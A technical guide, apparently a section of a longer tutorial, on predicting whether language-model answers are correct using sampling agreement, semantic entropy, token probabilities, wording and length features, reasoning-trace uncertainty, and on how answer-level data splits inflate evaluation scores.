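A split like the one in the second row can happen if two of the six answers add that the Volga flows into the Caspian Sea. The longer answer implies the shorter one, but not vice versa, so a strict test separates them. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which their method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and wrongly flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Merging is more dangerous than splitting for a filter, because it triples the agreement share of the wrong Danube answers.

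Similarity scores avoid the all-or-nothing decision. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, describe measures that treat the samples as a network with the similarities as connection strengths. One approximates the number of clusters, giving exactly 3 for the correct clustering above and a fractional number when answers are partly similar. A classifier can also learn how to weigh the similarities. *Assessing Confidence in Large Language Models by Classifying Task Correctness* uses the pairwise similarities themselves as features. On six datasets, this generally gave better calibrated and more predictive scores than the closest alternatives.

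Semantic entropy values from different studies are often not comparable. The count-based version cannot exceed ln K, which is 2.30 for ten samples, but Huang and colleagues found values above 100 for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA with an estimator based on sequence probabilities. Estimators can also give different values for the same cluster probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues' original estimator takes an unweighted average of −log p(c) over the clusters, which would give 1.34 in the river example. The later version by Farquhar and colleagues weights each cluster by its probability and gives 0.90. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the count-based version into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.61 here.

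### From reworded prompts

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly tests only one source of variation, the random choice of tokens. A builder can also write R rewordings of the question, collect one answer to each, and compute

stability = (number of rewordings whose answer has the same meaning as y) / R

Farquhar and colleagues suggested rephrasing as an extension of their method but did not test it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested a related change to the prompt by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. Ding gave 48 questions to gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini with the options in their original order and in two random orders, and drew 50 answers to each question in each order. The most frequent answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Some of the agreement among repeated answers therefore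 came from an option's position in the list.

Rewording a question can slightly change its meaning, and a different answer may then be correct. A model that answers both versions correctly would get a lower stability score. Someone should check at least a sample of the rewordings.

### Cost and access

| Feature | Extra answers to generate | Access needed | Same value for all answers to a question? |
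|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, length-normalised form, lowest token probability | none | probabilities of the generated tokens | no |
| Mean and maximum token entropy | none | probabilities of all tokens at each position | no, but nearly so for very short answers |
| Agreement share | K | text only | no |
| Mean similarity to the answer being judged | K | text only | no |
| Mean similarity over all pairs | K | text only | yes |
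| Number of meaning clusters | K | text only | yes |
| Semantic entropy | K | text only, or token probabilities for the weighted version | yes |
| Stability under rewording | R, plus the rewordings | text only | no |

If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens at each position, a program can still approximate token entropy from those. If the data already contain K answers to each question, as in the running example, computing the repeated-sample features for training requires no further generation. However, each time the predictor scores a new answer, the language model must generate more answers to the same question.

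Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, and the share that agree is still a rough estimate. If the model gives an answer 60% of the time, that share has a standard deviation of about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.07 with fifty. Sampling can stop early when the answers clearly agree. In a simulation on stored answers, Ding found that such a rule used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in the error rate of the majority answer.

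Clustering adds little computation compared with generating the samples because, as Kuhn and colleagues note, the comparison model is much smaller than the target model. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Comparing each new answer with one member of each existing cluster is usually enough, and takes between 12 and 22 comparisons in the river example, depending on the order of the answers.

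Extra samples do not always add much. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on Gemini 1.0 Pro, features from repeated answers used 15 additional samples per question. The best of them beat the best token-probability feature on every benchmark, but only by 0.01 to 0.07 in F1. A builder with access to token probabilities should probably try those first and then measure whether sampling improves the predictor enough to justify the extra computation.

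Access to token probabilities varies across commercial models and has changed over time. GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time they published. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro returned them, but the version of GPT-3.5 they used did not. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, used only repeated answers and self-ratings for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 because of interface limits, whereas Ding obtained token probabilities from gpt-4.1-mini in 2026. Before choosing features, a builder should send a test request to the exact model to check whether it returns token probabilities and for how many alternatives. The builder may also want to check the temperature setting, which affects every agreement feature and which Ding could not control for the Claude models. Features that need only text are easier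 to keep if the target model changes.

With open weights, a builder can also use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes while processing text. This needs no extra sampled answers, but one hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, so a classifier can easily overfit a small training set. A state taken before the model begins its answer depends only on the question. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on final hidden states, using 400 training questions per dataset. Its AUROC averaged 0.687, well below that of semantic entropy, and fell further when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

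### Which features serve which use

Like the easy-or-hard predictor in the running example, semantic entropy, the number of clusters and the mean similarity over all pairs can help an operator withhold answers but not choose between them. In the river example, the correct Volga answers and the wrong Danube answers all get a semantic entropy of 0.90. As evidence of self-knowledge, these features can at most support the claim that the model's behaviour reflects which questions it can answer, not that it can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

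The agreement share differs between answers to the same question, and picking the answer with the highest share is the same as taking a majority vote. This method, called self-consistency, is a well-known way to improve accuracy. A predictor that uses agreement alone cannot improve on it, and will always choose a wrong answer when the majority is wrong.

Token probabilities can add information to the vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on four reasoning datasets. They computed the length-normalised probability of each complete response, including its reasoning. Between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, the correct one had the higher probability 59.0% of the time. This signal is weak, but weighting the vote by it made ten samples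 as accurate as an average of 14.6 samples in an ordinary majority vote.

A feature that can differ between answers to one question can in principle serve all three uses, but only comparing answers to the same question can show that it helps choose between them.

### Confident, repeated errors

Agreement measures how consistent the target model's answers are, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer. If all ten samples wrongly name the Danube, the agreement share is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, the same values as when all ten correctly name the Volga. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that semantic entropy detects "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it, so semantic entropy will be low.

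Ding measured how often this happens on difficult questions. In the main experiment, 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding computed the rank correlation between the share of answers that matched the majority answer and whether the majority answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was generally higher on AIME, where a model that is guessing has many more possible answers to choose from.

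The GPQA results include a smaller check on Claude models, with 48 questions and ten answers to each:

| Target model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Majority answer wrong, at least 80% agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 0.21 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 36% | 0.35 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% | 0.38 |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 |
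| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% | 0.44 |

Showing only answers with at least 80% agreement would reduce the error rate for gpt-4.1, the largest of the three OpenAI models, from 52% to just 48%. The threshold removed few answers because the model reached that level of agreement on 77% of the questions. Opus 4.7 had a similar problem, reaching the threshold on 88% of its questions. Filtering by agreement worked much better for Sonnet 4.6, but the exact figures for the Claude models are uncertain because they come from only 48 questions.

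These error rates may not apply to other models or to easier questions. The main experiment left out models trained to reason before answering, and Ding notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which makes confident errors look more common than they are. The students also did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with versions from April 2025 and again found that gpt-4.1 gave more consistent answers than gpt-4.1-mini (average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82) but was not more accurate.

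Asking a different model for a second opinion only partly solves the problem. gpt-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both answered 14 of the same GPQA questions wrongly, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About 5 matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picked each wrong option. Haiku 4.5 also shared significantly more of gpt-4.1's wrong answers than expected, but the excess for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Shared training text, common misconceptions or faulty questions could explain the overlap.

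Wang and colleagues studied confident errors that arise when a model learns an association that is common in its training text but does not hold in the case it is asked about. They invented 20,000 people with birthplaces, employers and other attributes, and trained small GPT-2-style models on half of them. In the training text, a surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of unknown people, created by changing the middle names of those 2,000. A detector had to separate answers about known people from answers about unknown ones.

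When ρ was 0, some detectors did this well. As ρ rose to 0.9, the AUROC of perplexity, token entropy and most other methods fell sharply, probably because a model can name the birthplace suggested by an unknown person's surname as confidently as it recalls a known person's birthplace. The same decline appeared when the researchers continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented people. The test measures whether a detector can recognise invented people, which is narrower than judging correctness in general, but its advantage is that the researchers controlled the association directly.

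They also looked for the effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer, divided by the number that mention either. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which is much more strongly associated with "computer scientist" (0.079, against 0.010 for the Academy).

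Questions with stronger associations had more agreement among ten answers. This alone is weak evidence, because correct answers about well-documented subjects probably also have strong associations. The detectors' results for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B are stronger evidence. As the association grew, the detectors became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers, and most were barely better than chance in the fifth of questions with the strongest associations. The detectors included classifiers trained on hidden states, so access to the model's internal activity did not remove the problem.

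Training can correct the probability that a reliability predictor assigns to answers with high agreement. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA, the predictor would learn that answers with at least 80% agreement are correct about half the time. But it can rank a repeated correct answer above a repeated error only if at least one feature differs between them.

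## Features from wording, length and self-report

The text of an answer supplies further features, and computing them takes neither extra samples nor token probabilities. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) computes more than twenty from each response with spaCy, a language-processing library, including word count, vocabulary diversity, readability and the frequency of hedges (expressions of doubt). The basic counts look like this for four invented answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened:

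| Answer | Words | Hedges, short list | Hedges, broad list | Certainty words | Names | Numbers | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| I think the Suez Canal probably opened in 1869, but I could be mistaken. | 14 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The Suez Canal definitely opened in 1869. | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The Suez Canal definitely opened in 1896. | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

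The three true answers have different features, while the false one has the same features as the true answer above it.

The short list comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) and has only twelve entries, such as "might", "perhaps" and "probably". The paper matches only whole words, so "may" is not found inside "maybe", and skips a match if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three tokens before it. The broad list, from *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), adds phrases such as "I think" but also "typically" and "approximately". It would count two hedges in "Water typically boils at approximately 100 °C", a sentence that expresses no doubt.

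A language model can replace the word list. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract the hedges from a sentence, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, based only on its wording. Using a model catches unusual phrasings, but it takes more computation and makes the feature depend on which models do the rating.

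### What the counts may reflect

Length can track correctness because a model that lacks the answer may pad its reply or list alternatives. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer even when a judging model labelled the answers, so the length bias of overlap labels does not fully explain the pattern. But length also depends on the topic, the prompt and who is asking. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 50 medical questions, with and without an opening such as "As a physician, I need to know". Stating any identity made the answers about 45% longer. A predictor with a negative weight on length would give these longer answers lower scores, even though the added length came from the stated identity.

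Hedging has the most obvious link to correctness, but in the same study it was a weak signal. The models (gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) also answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail removed. They hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. For a yes-or-no feature of this kind,

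AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers with a hedge − share of correct answers with a hedge) / 2

which gives 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their three-level scale. About 70% of the pairs are ties, usually because neither answer contains a hedge.

How often a model hedges also varies. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) measured how often claims that a Qwen and a Llama model made "as far as I know" were right:

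| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: answers | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

In both models, accuracy falls as expressed certainty falls, so the wording helps predict correctness where it occurs. But 67% of the Qwen model's answers had no wording that expressed certainty or doubt, compared with 29% of Llama's. Answers without such wording were also less accurate than confident ones, so a builder should count certainty words separately instead of treating every answer without a hedge as certain.

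A named-entity recogniser can count the names of people, places and organisations, and a pattern search can count numbers. Each detail is another chance to be wrong, but a model may also give more details on subjects it knows well, so it's hard to predict whether the weight on these counts will be positive or negative. The counts also depend on the type of question, because "who" questions call for names and "when" questions for dates. Leaving out names and numbers that already occur in the question removes some of this dependence. In the Suez example, only the year would remain.

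### Word sequences

A builder can let the data choose the phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and each n-gram can be a feature. Mielke and colleagues did this in 2020 with the sequences of two to seven words that occurred at least five times in their human-marked test data: 1,166 from the questions and 1,882 from the chatbot's answers. They fitted one logistic regression to predict correctness from the question phrases and another to predict it from the answer phrases. To keep only the most useful phrases, they used an L1 penalty, which adds

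λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

to the quantity that fitting minimises. This sets most of the weights w to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. These two regressions, and two similar ones for how certain an answer sounded, each kept between 9 and 19 phrases.

Questions that began with "Who" or "Which" were more likely to get wrong answers, and those that began with "What is the" were more likely to get correct ones. (The caption of the table of weights gives the opposite signs, but the text describes "who" and "which" questions as difficult.) "Who" and "Which" also predicted that the answer would sound less certain or miss the question, so a hedge count can partly reflect the question type. The individual weights are rough evidence, since only about 5% of the 4,793 answers were correct and the regressions describe the data they were fitted to.

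The question-side result implies that some of a predictor's success can come from detecting which questions are hard, as with the easy-or-hard predictor in the running example. The calibrator that Mielke and colleagues trained on the question alone gives an idea of how much. Its log loss, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, was 0.180, compared with 0.165 for the full calibrator. Always predicting a 4.8% chance of a correct answer, which was the chatbot's accuracy, would score about 0.193, so the question alone gave a little under half of the full calibrator's improvement over that constant guess.

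Question wording is linked to errors in newer models too. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) analyzed 369,837 queries from 13 datasets and found a higher risk of false answers when questions were underspecified or had deeply nested clauses. Rare words, superlatives and complex negation made little difference. Sadi and colleagues tested underspecification experimentally and found that removing a key detail raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be due to chance.

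### Stated confidence

The target model can also rate its own answer. In one version it writes a number, such as 80%, which a program extracts from the text. In the other, a program asks the model whether the answer is correct and computes

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities of the two replies. Either value should track correctness if the model can recognise its mistakes, but Kumaran found that numerical self-ratings generally ranked answers less well than answer probability did.

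*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes two reasons for poor self-ratings. First, the ratings bunch together. When Qwen3-8B rated its TriviaQA answers, so many had a P(True) near 1 that no threshold could accept a useful share of the correct answers without also accepting about 24% of the wrong ones. Second, mentioning a claim in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in it. A model that doesn't know when someone was born might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and also 60% to 1990.

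Their correction asks the model to rate several competing answers separately and divides by the total:

corrected confidence = stated confidence / max(1, total over all competing answers)

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the Volga as the longest river in Europe, but also 0.8 to the Danube and 0.3 to the Rhine. The total is 2.0, and dividing by it reduces the confidence in the Volga to 0.45. If the model had assigned the other two rivers 0.05 each, the total would be 1.0 and the confidence would stay at 0.9. The full method also uses a small model to detect paraphrases, so that it does not count the same answer twice.

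On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten candidate answers each, the average total was higher for the questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin then averaged the corrected confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. Across the models they tested, this gave a lower calibration error than the best alternative, by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. A trained predictor could use the raw rating, the total and the agreement share as separate features. The total describes the question more than any one answer, so it will not help much in choosing between answers to the same question.

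### Long reasoning text

Reasoning models write a long text, called a trace, before the final answer. Answers that follow longer traces are generally more likely to be wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern in nearly all the models it tested. The pattern held even for outputs well below the length limit, so answers cut off by the limit cannot fully explain it. Question difficulty could explain it, since hard questions lead to both longer traces and more errors.

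Comparing traces for the same question rules out that explanation. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect responses. Incorrect responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 100 or more samples per question. Correct responses were shorter in reasoning models, but general-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B showed no stable relation between length and correctness.

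The relation between answer length and accuracy varies even among reasoning models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to the MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and 44.4% in the longest, whereas QwQ-32B's fell by only about 27 percentage points and Qwen3's varied little with length. However, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy first rose with length and then fell for both Qwen3 and gpt-oss. A single weight on length cannot represent this rise and fall, so a logistic regression would need length groups or a squared term.

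How trace length relates to correctness also depends on the task. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 in the longest.

Length itself probably does not cause the errors. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) paired shorter and longer responses from the same model that followed the same plan for the same question. Across 25 models, the extra tokens left accuracy essentially unchanged. The within-question gaps in the other studies may therefore come from abandoned attempts. Consistent with this, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested ten reasoning models on mathematics and science and found that, after controlling for the question, the share of steps in failed branches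 predicted correctness better than length did.

The words in a trace can also help predict whether the answer is correct. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) found that words such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard" were the strongest signs of error in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), incorrect explanations contained more tentative words and more phrases such as "I think" and "I realize", while correct ones contained more causal language.

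But a word that sounds doubtful may not indicate doubt. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of the phrase regression on traces from nine models, with separate regressions for correctness and for the probability that the model gave its chosen option. They rescaled the phrase counts so that longer traces would not get larger values just for being long. In a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled from Qwen, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and "double check" with lower confidence.

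### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses the token probabilities along a trace instead of the trace's words. At every token it computes the entropy, the variance p(1 − p) of the token's probability p, and a measure of how much p would change with small changes in the model's weights. It computes all three for both the next token and the eventual answer, and derives its 30 features from the resulting six series. The early, middle and late averages cover the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace.

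The study trained two classifiers on these features, a logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It used five-fold validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set, and averaging the results. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and ProntoQA contains small logic puzzles.

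| Target model | GSM8K, logistic | GSM8K, boosting | ProntoQA, logistic | ProntoQA, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.519 | 0.476 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.639 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.551 |

The simpler classifier was better in nine of ten cases. On GSM8K the features worked for all five models, but on ProntoQA the predictions for two models were close to chance. A few features accounted for most of the performance. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, the five next-token entropy features alone reached 0.788. Uncertainty was generally higher throughout incorrect traces and fell less as they went on.

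Each model answered each question once, so these AUROC values cannot show whether the features would help choose between attempts at the same question. The study dropped about 10% of the two reasoning models' traces, which never reached a final answer, but an operator would have to deal with those cases.

With features from only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801, so an operator might be able to stop a failing attempt before it finishes. How much computation this saves depends on the model, since 300 tokens may be most of a short solution.

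### Changing the words without changing the fact

A predictor that relies on wording would give the three true Suez answers different scores. Suppose a logistic regression gives the plain answer 0.80 and has a weight of −0.8 for each hedge on the short list. The version with two hedges then scores 0.45, although it gives the same date. If the weight for a certainty word is +0.5, adding "definitely" raises the plain answer's score to 0.87, whether the answer gives the correct date, 1869, or the wrong one, 1896.

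Language models often change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. A judging model compared the certainty expressed before and after, and its judgments agreed with the consensus of human markers better than the average individual marker's did. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the certainty, and the figure reached 75.3% for findings rewritten as news. On these scientific texts, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B were roughly balanced. In a radiology report, Qwen3 8B turned a possible explanation for a finding into a definite one.

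If a product uses a second model to polish or summarise answers, the number of hedges in the final text partly reflects the second model's wording. The predictor should therefore take its wording features from the original answer.

A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can have the same effect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses two prompts that differ mainly in whether they include an instruction to hedge when uncertain, so the prompt writer partly controls how much the model hedges. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a hedge, and 30% of those are correct, compared with 70% of the other 800. A predictor whose only feature is whether the answer contains a hedge has an AUROC of 0.64. If a new prompt forbids hedging and the facts in the answers stay the same, every answer scores 0.70 and the AUROC drops to 0.5. If the new prompt instead makes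 every answer begin with "I think", every answer scores 0.30, although 62% are still correct.

A model update can do this without any change to the prompt. When Belem and colleagues had Claude models rewrite findings as news, Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty in 49.6% of cases and the larger Opus 4.7 in 31.7%. Builders should therefore track the average of each wording feature after deployment and label a new sample if it shifts. (Transfer between models raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

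### Three tests for reliance on style

1. **Rewrite the answers in a fixed style and rescore them.** Have a language model turn each test answer into, for example, one plain sentence without hedges or certainty words. Then recompute the wording features, leave all other features as they were, and run the predictor without retraining it. The fall in AUROC measures how much the predictor relied on the original style. Such reliance may have been justified, since hedges do carry some information, but the predictor will lose that part of its performance if the style changes.

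The rewrites need to be checked. About 40% of those by Belem and colleagues' models changed the certainty, even though the instructions were to preserve meaning and certainty. A program can confirm that the hedges are gone, and someone should compare a sample with the originals to make sure the claims are the same. It is also important to rewrite existing answers, because prompting the target model for new ones in a different style can change its accuracy. When Ozaki and colleagues told models to avoid five phrases, the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled from Llama fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, while that of Qwen 2.5 rose from 27.4% to 50.1%.

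2. **Match correct and incorrect answers on length.** Pair each correct answer with an incorrect one of nearly the same length, if possible to the same question, and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones are short. A predictor that only prefers short answers has an AUROC of 0.70 on all pairs but 0.50 on matched pairs. Matching discards answers that have no partner, so the number of remaining pairs belongs in the results. For reasoning traces, it can also remove real evidence if failed attempts are what made the trace long.

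3. **Report the predictor with and without wording features.** Train one version on all features, one without wording and length, and one on wording and length alone, using the same training and test questions. *HalluCounter* (2025) is a small example: adding answer length and the number of punctuation marks to a trained detector of false answers improved its accuracy only modestly. If the version without these features does nearly as well as the full one, it is probably the better choice, because a new prompt or house style is less likely to upset it.

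## Splitting the data so that test questions are new

Once the answers have labels and features, the builder divides them into training and test data. A question-level split shuffles the questions and puts all the answers to a question in the same set, so the test questions are new. An answer-level split shuffles the individual answers and puts, say, 75% of them in the training set. If each question has several answers, most questions will then appear in both sets, and the predictor can score well on the test answers by recognising their questions.

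The answer-level split is a case of leakage, where training or model selection uses information that distorts the test score and would be unavailable for a new case. Users mostly ask questions that have no marked answers, so a test on familiar questions measures performance that the operator cannot get in practice. If each question has only one answer, the answer-level and question-level splits are the same unless questions repeat.

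### What a familiar question is worth

Suppose each question has ten answers and each answer goes into training with probability 0.75. A question stays out of the test data only if all ten answers go into training, and stays out of training only if none do. The probability that it ends up on both sides is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

Almost every test answer belongs to a question that also has answers in the training data. A test answer's question is new only if the other nine answers to it are also in the test data, which has a probability of 0.25⁹, or about 1 in 262,000. On average, 6.75 of the other nine are in the training data.

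The running example shows how much this can add to a score. The target model gets 500 easy questions right 90% of the time and 500 hard ones right 10% of the time. This calculation assumes that each answer is right or wrong independently, so an easy question may have eight or ten correct answers out of ten instead of exactly nine. A lookup predictor stores the share of each question's training answers that are correct and uses it to score every test answer to that question, ignoring the answer itself.

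To find its AUROC on the leaky test, draw one correct and one wrong test answer:

| Correct answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Share of pairs | Chance that the correct answer scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | almost 1 | 0.81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
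| Hard question | Easy question | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | almost 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.90. With about seven training answers per question, the stored share is almost always higher for an easy question than for a hard one. Two easy questions have different stored shares only by luck, and this luck is unrelated to whether a particular test answer is correct, so those pairs count half.

With a question-level split, the lookup predictor has no entry for any test question, so it gives every test answer the same default score, such as the overall share of correct answers in training. All pairs are then tied, so the AUROC is 0.50.

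The easy-or-hard predictor from the first section also had an AUROC of 0.90, but it could tell easy questions from hard ones without marked answers to those questions. It would still score 0.90 on new questions and help an operator withhold doubtful answers. An answer-level split gives this predictor the same score as the useless lookup table.

Real predictors rarely receive a question number as a feature, but other features can also identify the question. Semantic entropy has the same value for all ten answers to a question, and that value is probably unique to the question if computed from token probabilities. A random forest can then isolate the question and memorise its success rate. A logistic regression with ten features has far too few weights to memorise a thousand success rates, so it should gain much less. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers that depend on the prompt, so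 almost any classifier can easily use them to memorise success rates.

Repeated answers are a further problem. If six of ten sampled answers to a question are "the Volga", an answer-level split will usually put copies, with the same label, in both the training and test sets. A predictor that matches the test copies to the training copies can then rank that question's answers correctly, so even the within-question AUROC can be too high.

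### The same predictors under both splits

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) measured this effect on real predictors in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. They sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. Then they trained and tested three predictors under both splits, keeping the answers, labels, features and training procedure fixed.

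All three predictors use the target model's hidden states. HARP takes the final layer and keeps only the directions that have little influence on the next token. ACT-ViT applies a network design from image recognition to a grid of layers and tokens. LOTUS, the researchers' own method, compresses nine middle layers into 896 features for a random forest. Of the two datasets not yet described, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and TyDiQA supplies a passage with each question. The table gives the AUROC with the question-level split and then with the answer-level split, each averaged over five random splits.

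| Target model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.677 → 0.810 | 0.791 → 0.829 | 0.793 → 0.911 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.775 → 0.852 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.878 → 0.940 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.888 → 0.925 | 0.928 → 0.936 | 0.917 → 0.941 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA | 0.799 → 0.918 | 0.828 → 0.868 | 0.879 → 0.947 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.806 → 0.866 | 0.830 → 0.874 | 0.854 → 0.920 |
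| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.796 → 0.848 | 0.891 → 0.907 | 0.892 → 0.944 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.825 → 0.881 | 0.878 → 0.897 | 0.847 → 0.895 |
| Llama, TyDiQA | 0.750 → 0.857 | 0.794 → 0.847 | 0.825 → 0.901 |

The answer-level split gave the higher score in all 24 comparisons. The gains ranged from less than 0.01 to more than 0.13, and the largest was for HARP on NQ-Open with Qwen (0.8103 against 0.6773). HARP's scores in that setting had a standard deviation of about 0.02 under either split, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that gain.

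Because some predictors gain more from leakage than others, it can also change which one looks best. On TyDiQA with Qwen, HARP beat ACT-ViT by 0.05 under the answer-level split but lost to it by 0.03 under the question-level split. Leakage can also exaggerate a trained predictor's lead over untrained scores, which have no labels to memorise. On NQ-Open with Qwen, the best untrained score was the word overlap among repeated answers, with an AUROC of 0.660. HARP's lead over it was 0.15 with the answer-level split but only 0.02 with the question-level split. On TriviaQA, however, HARP kept a clear lead on new questions (0.888, against 0.754 for perplexity).

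Scores from a leaky split can also look more stable. The standard deviation of LOTUS's AUROC on NQ-Open with Qwen was 0.052 with the question-level split and 0.010 with the answer-level split, so small error bars don't show that a split is free of leakage.

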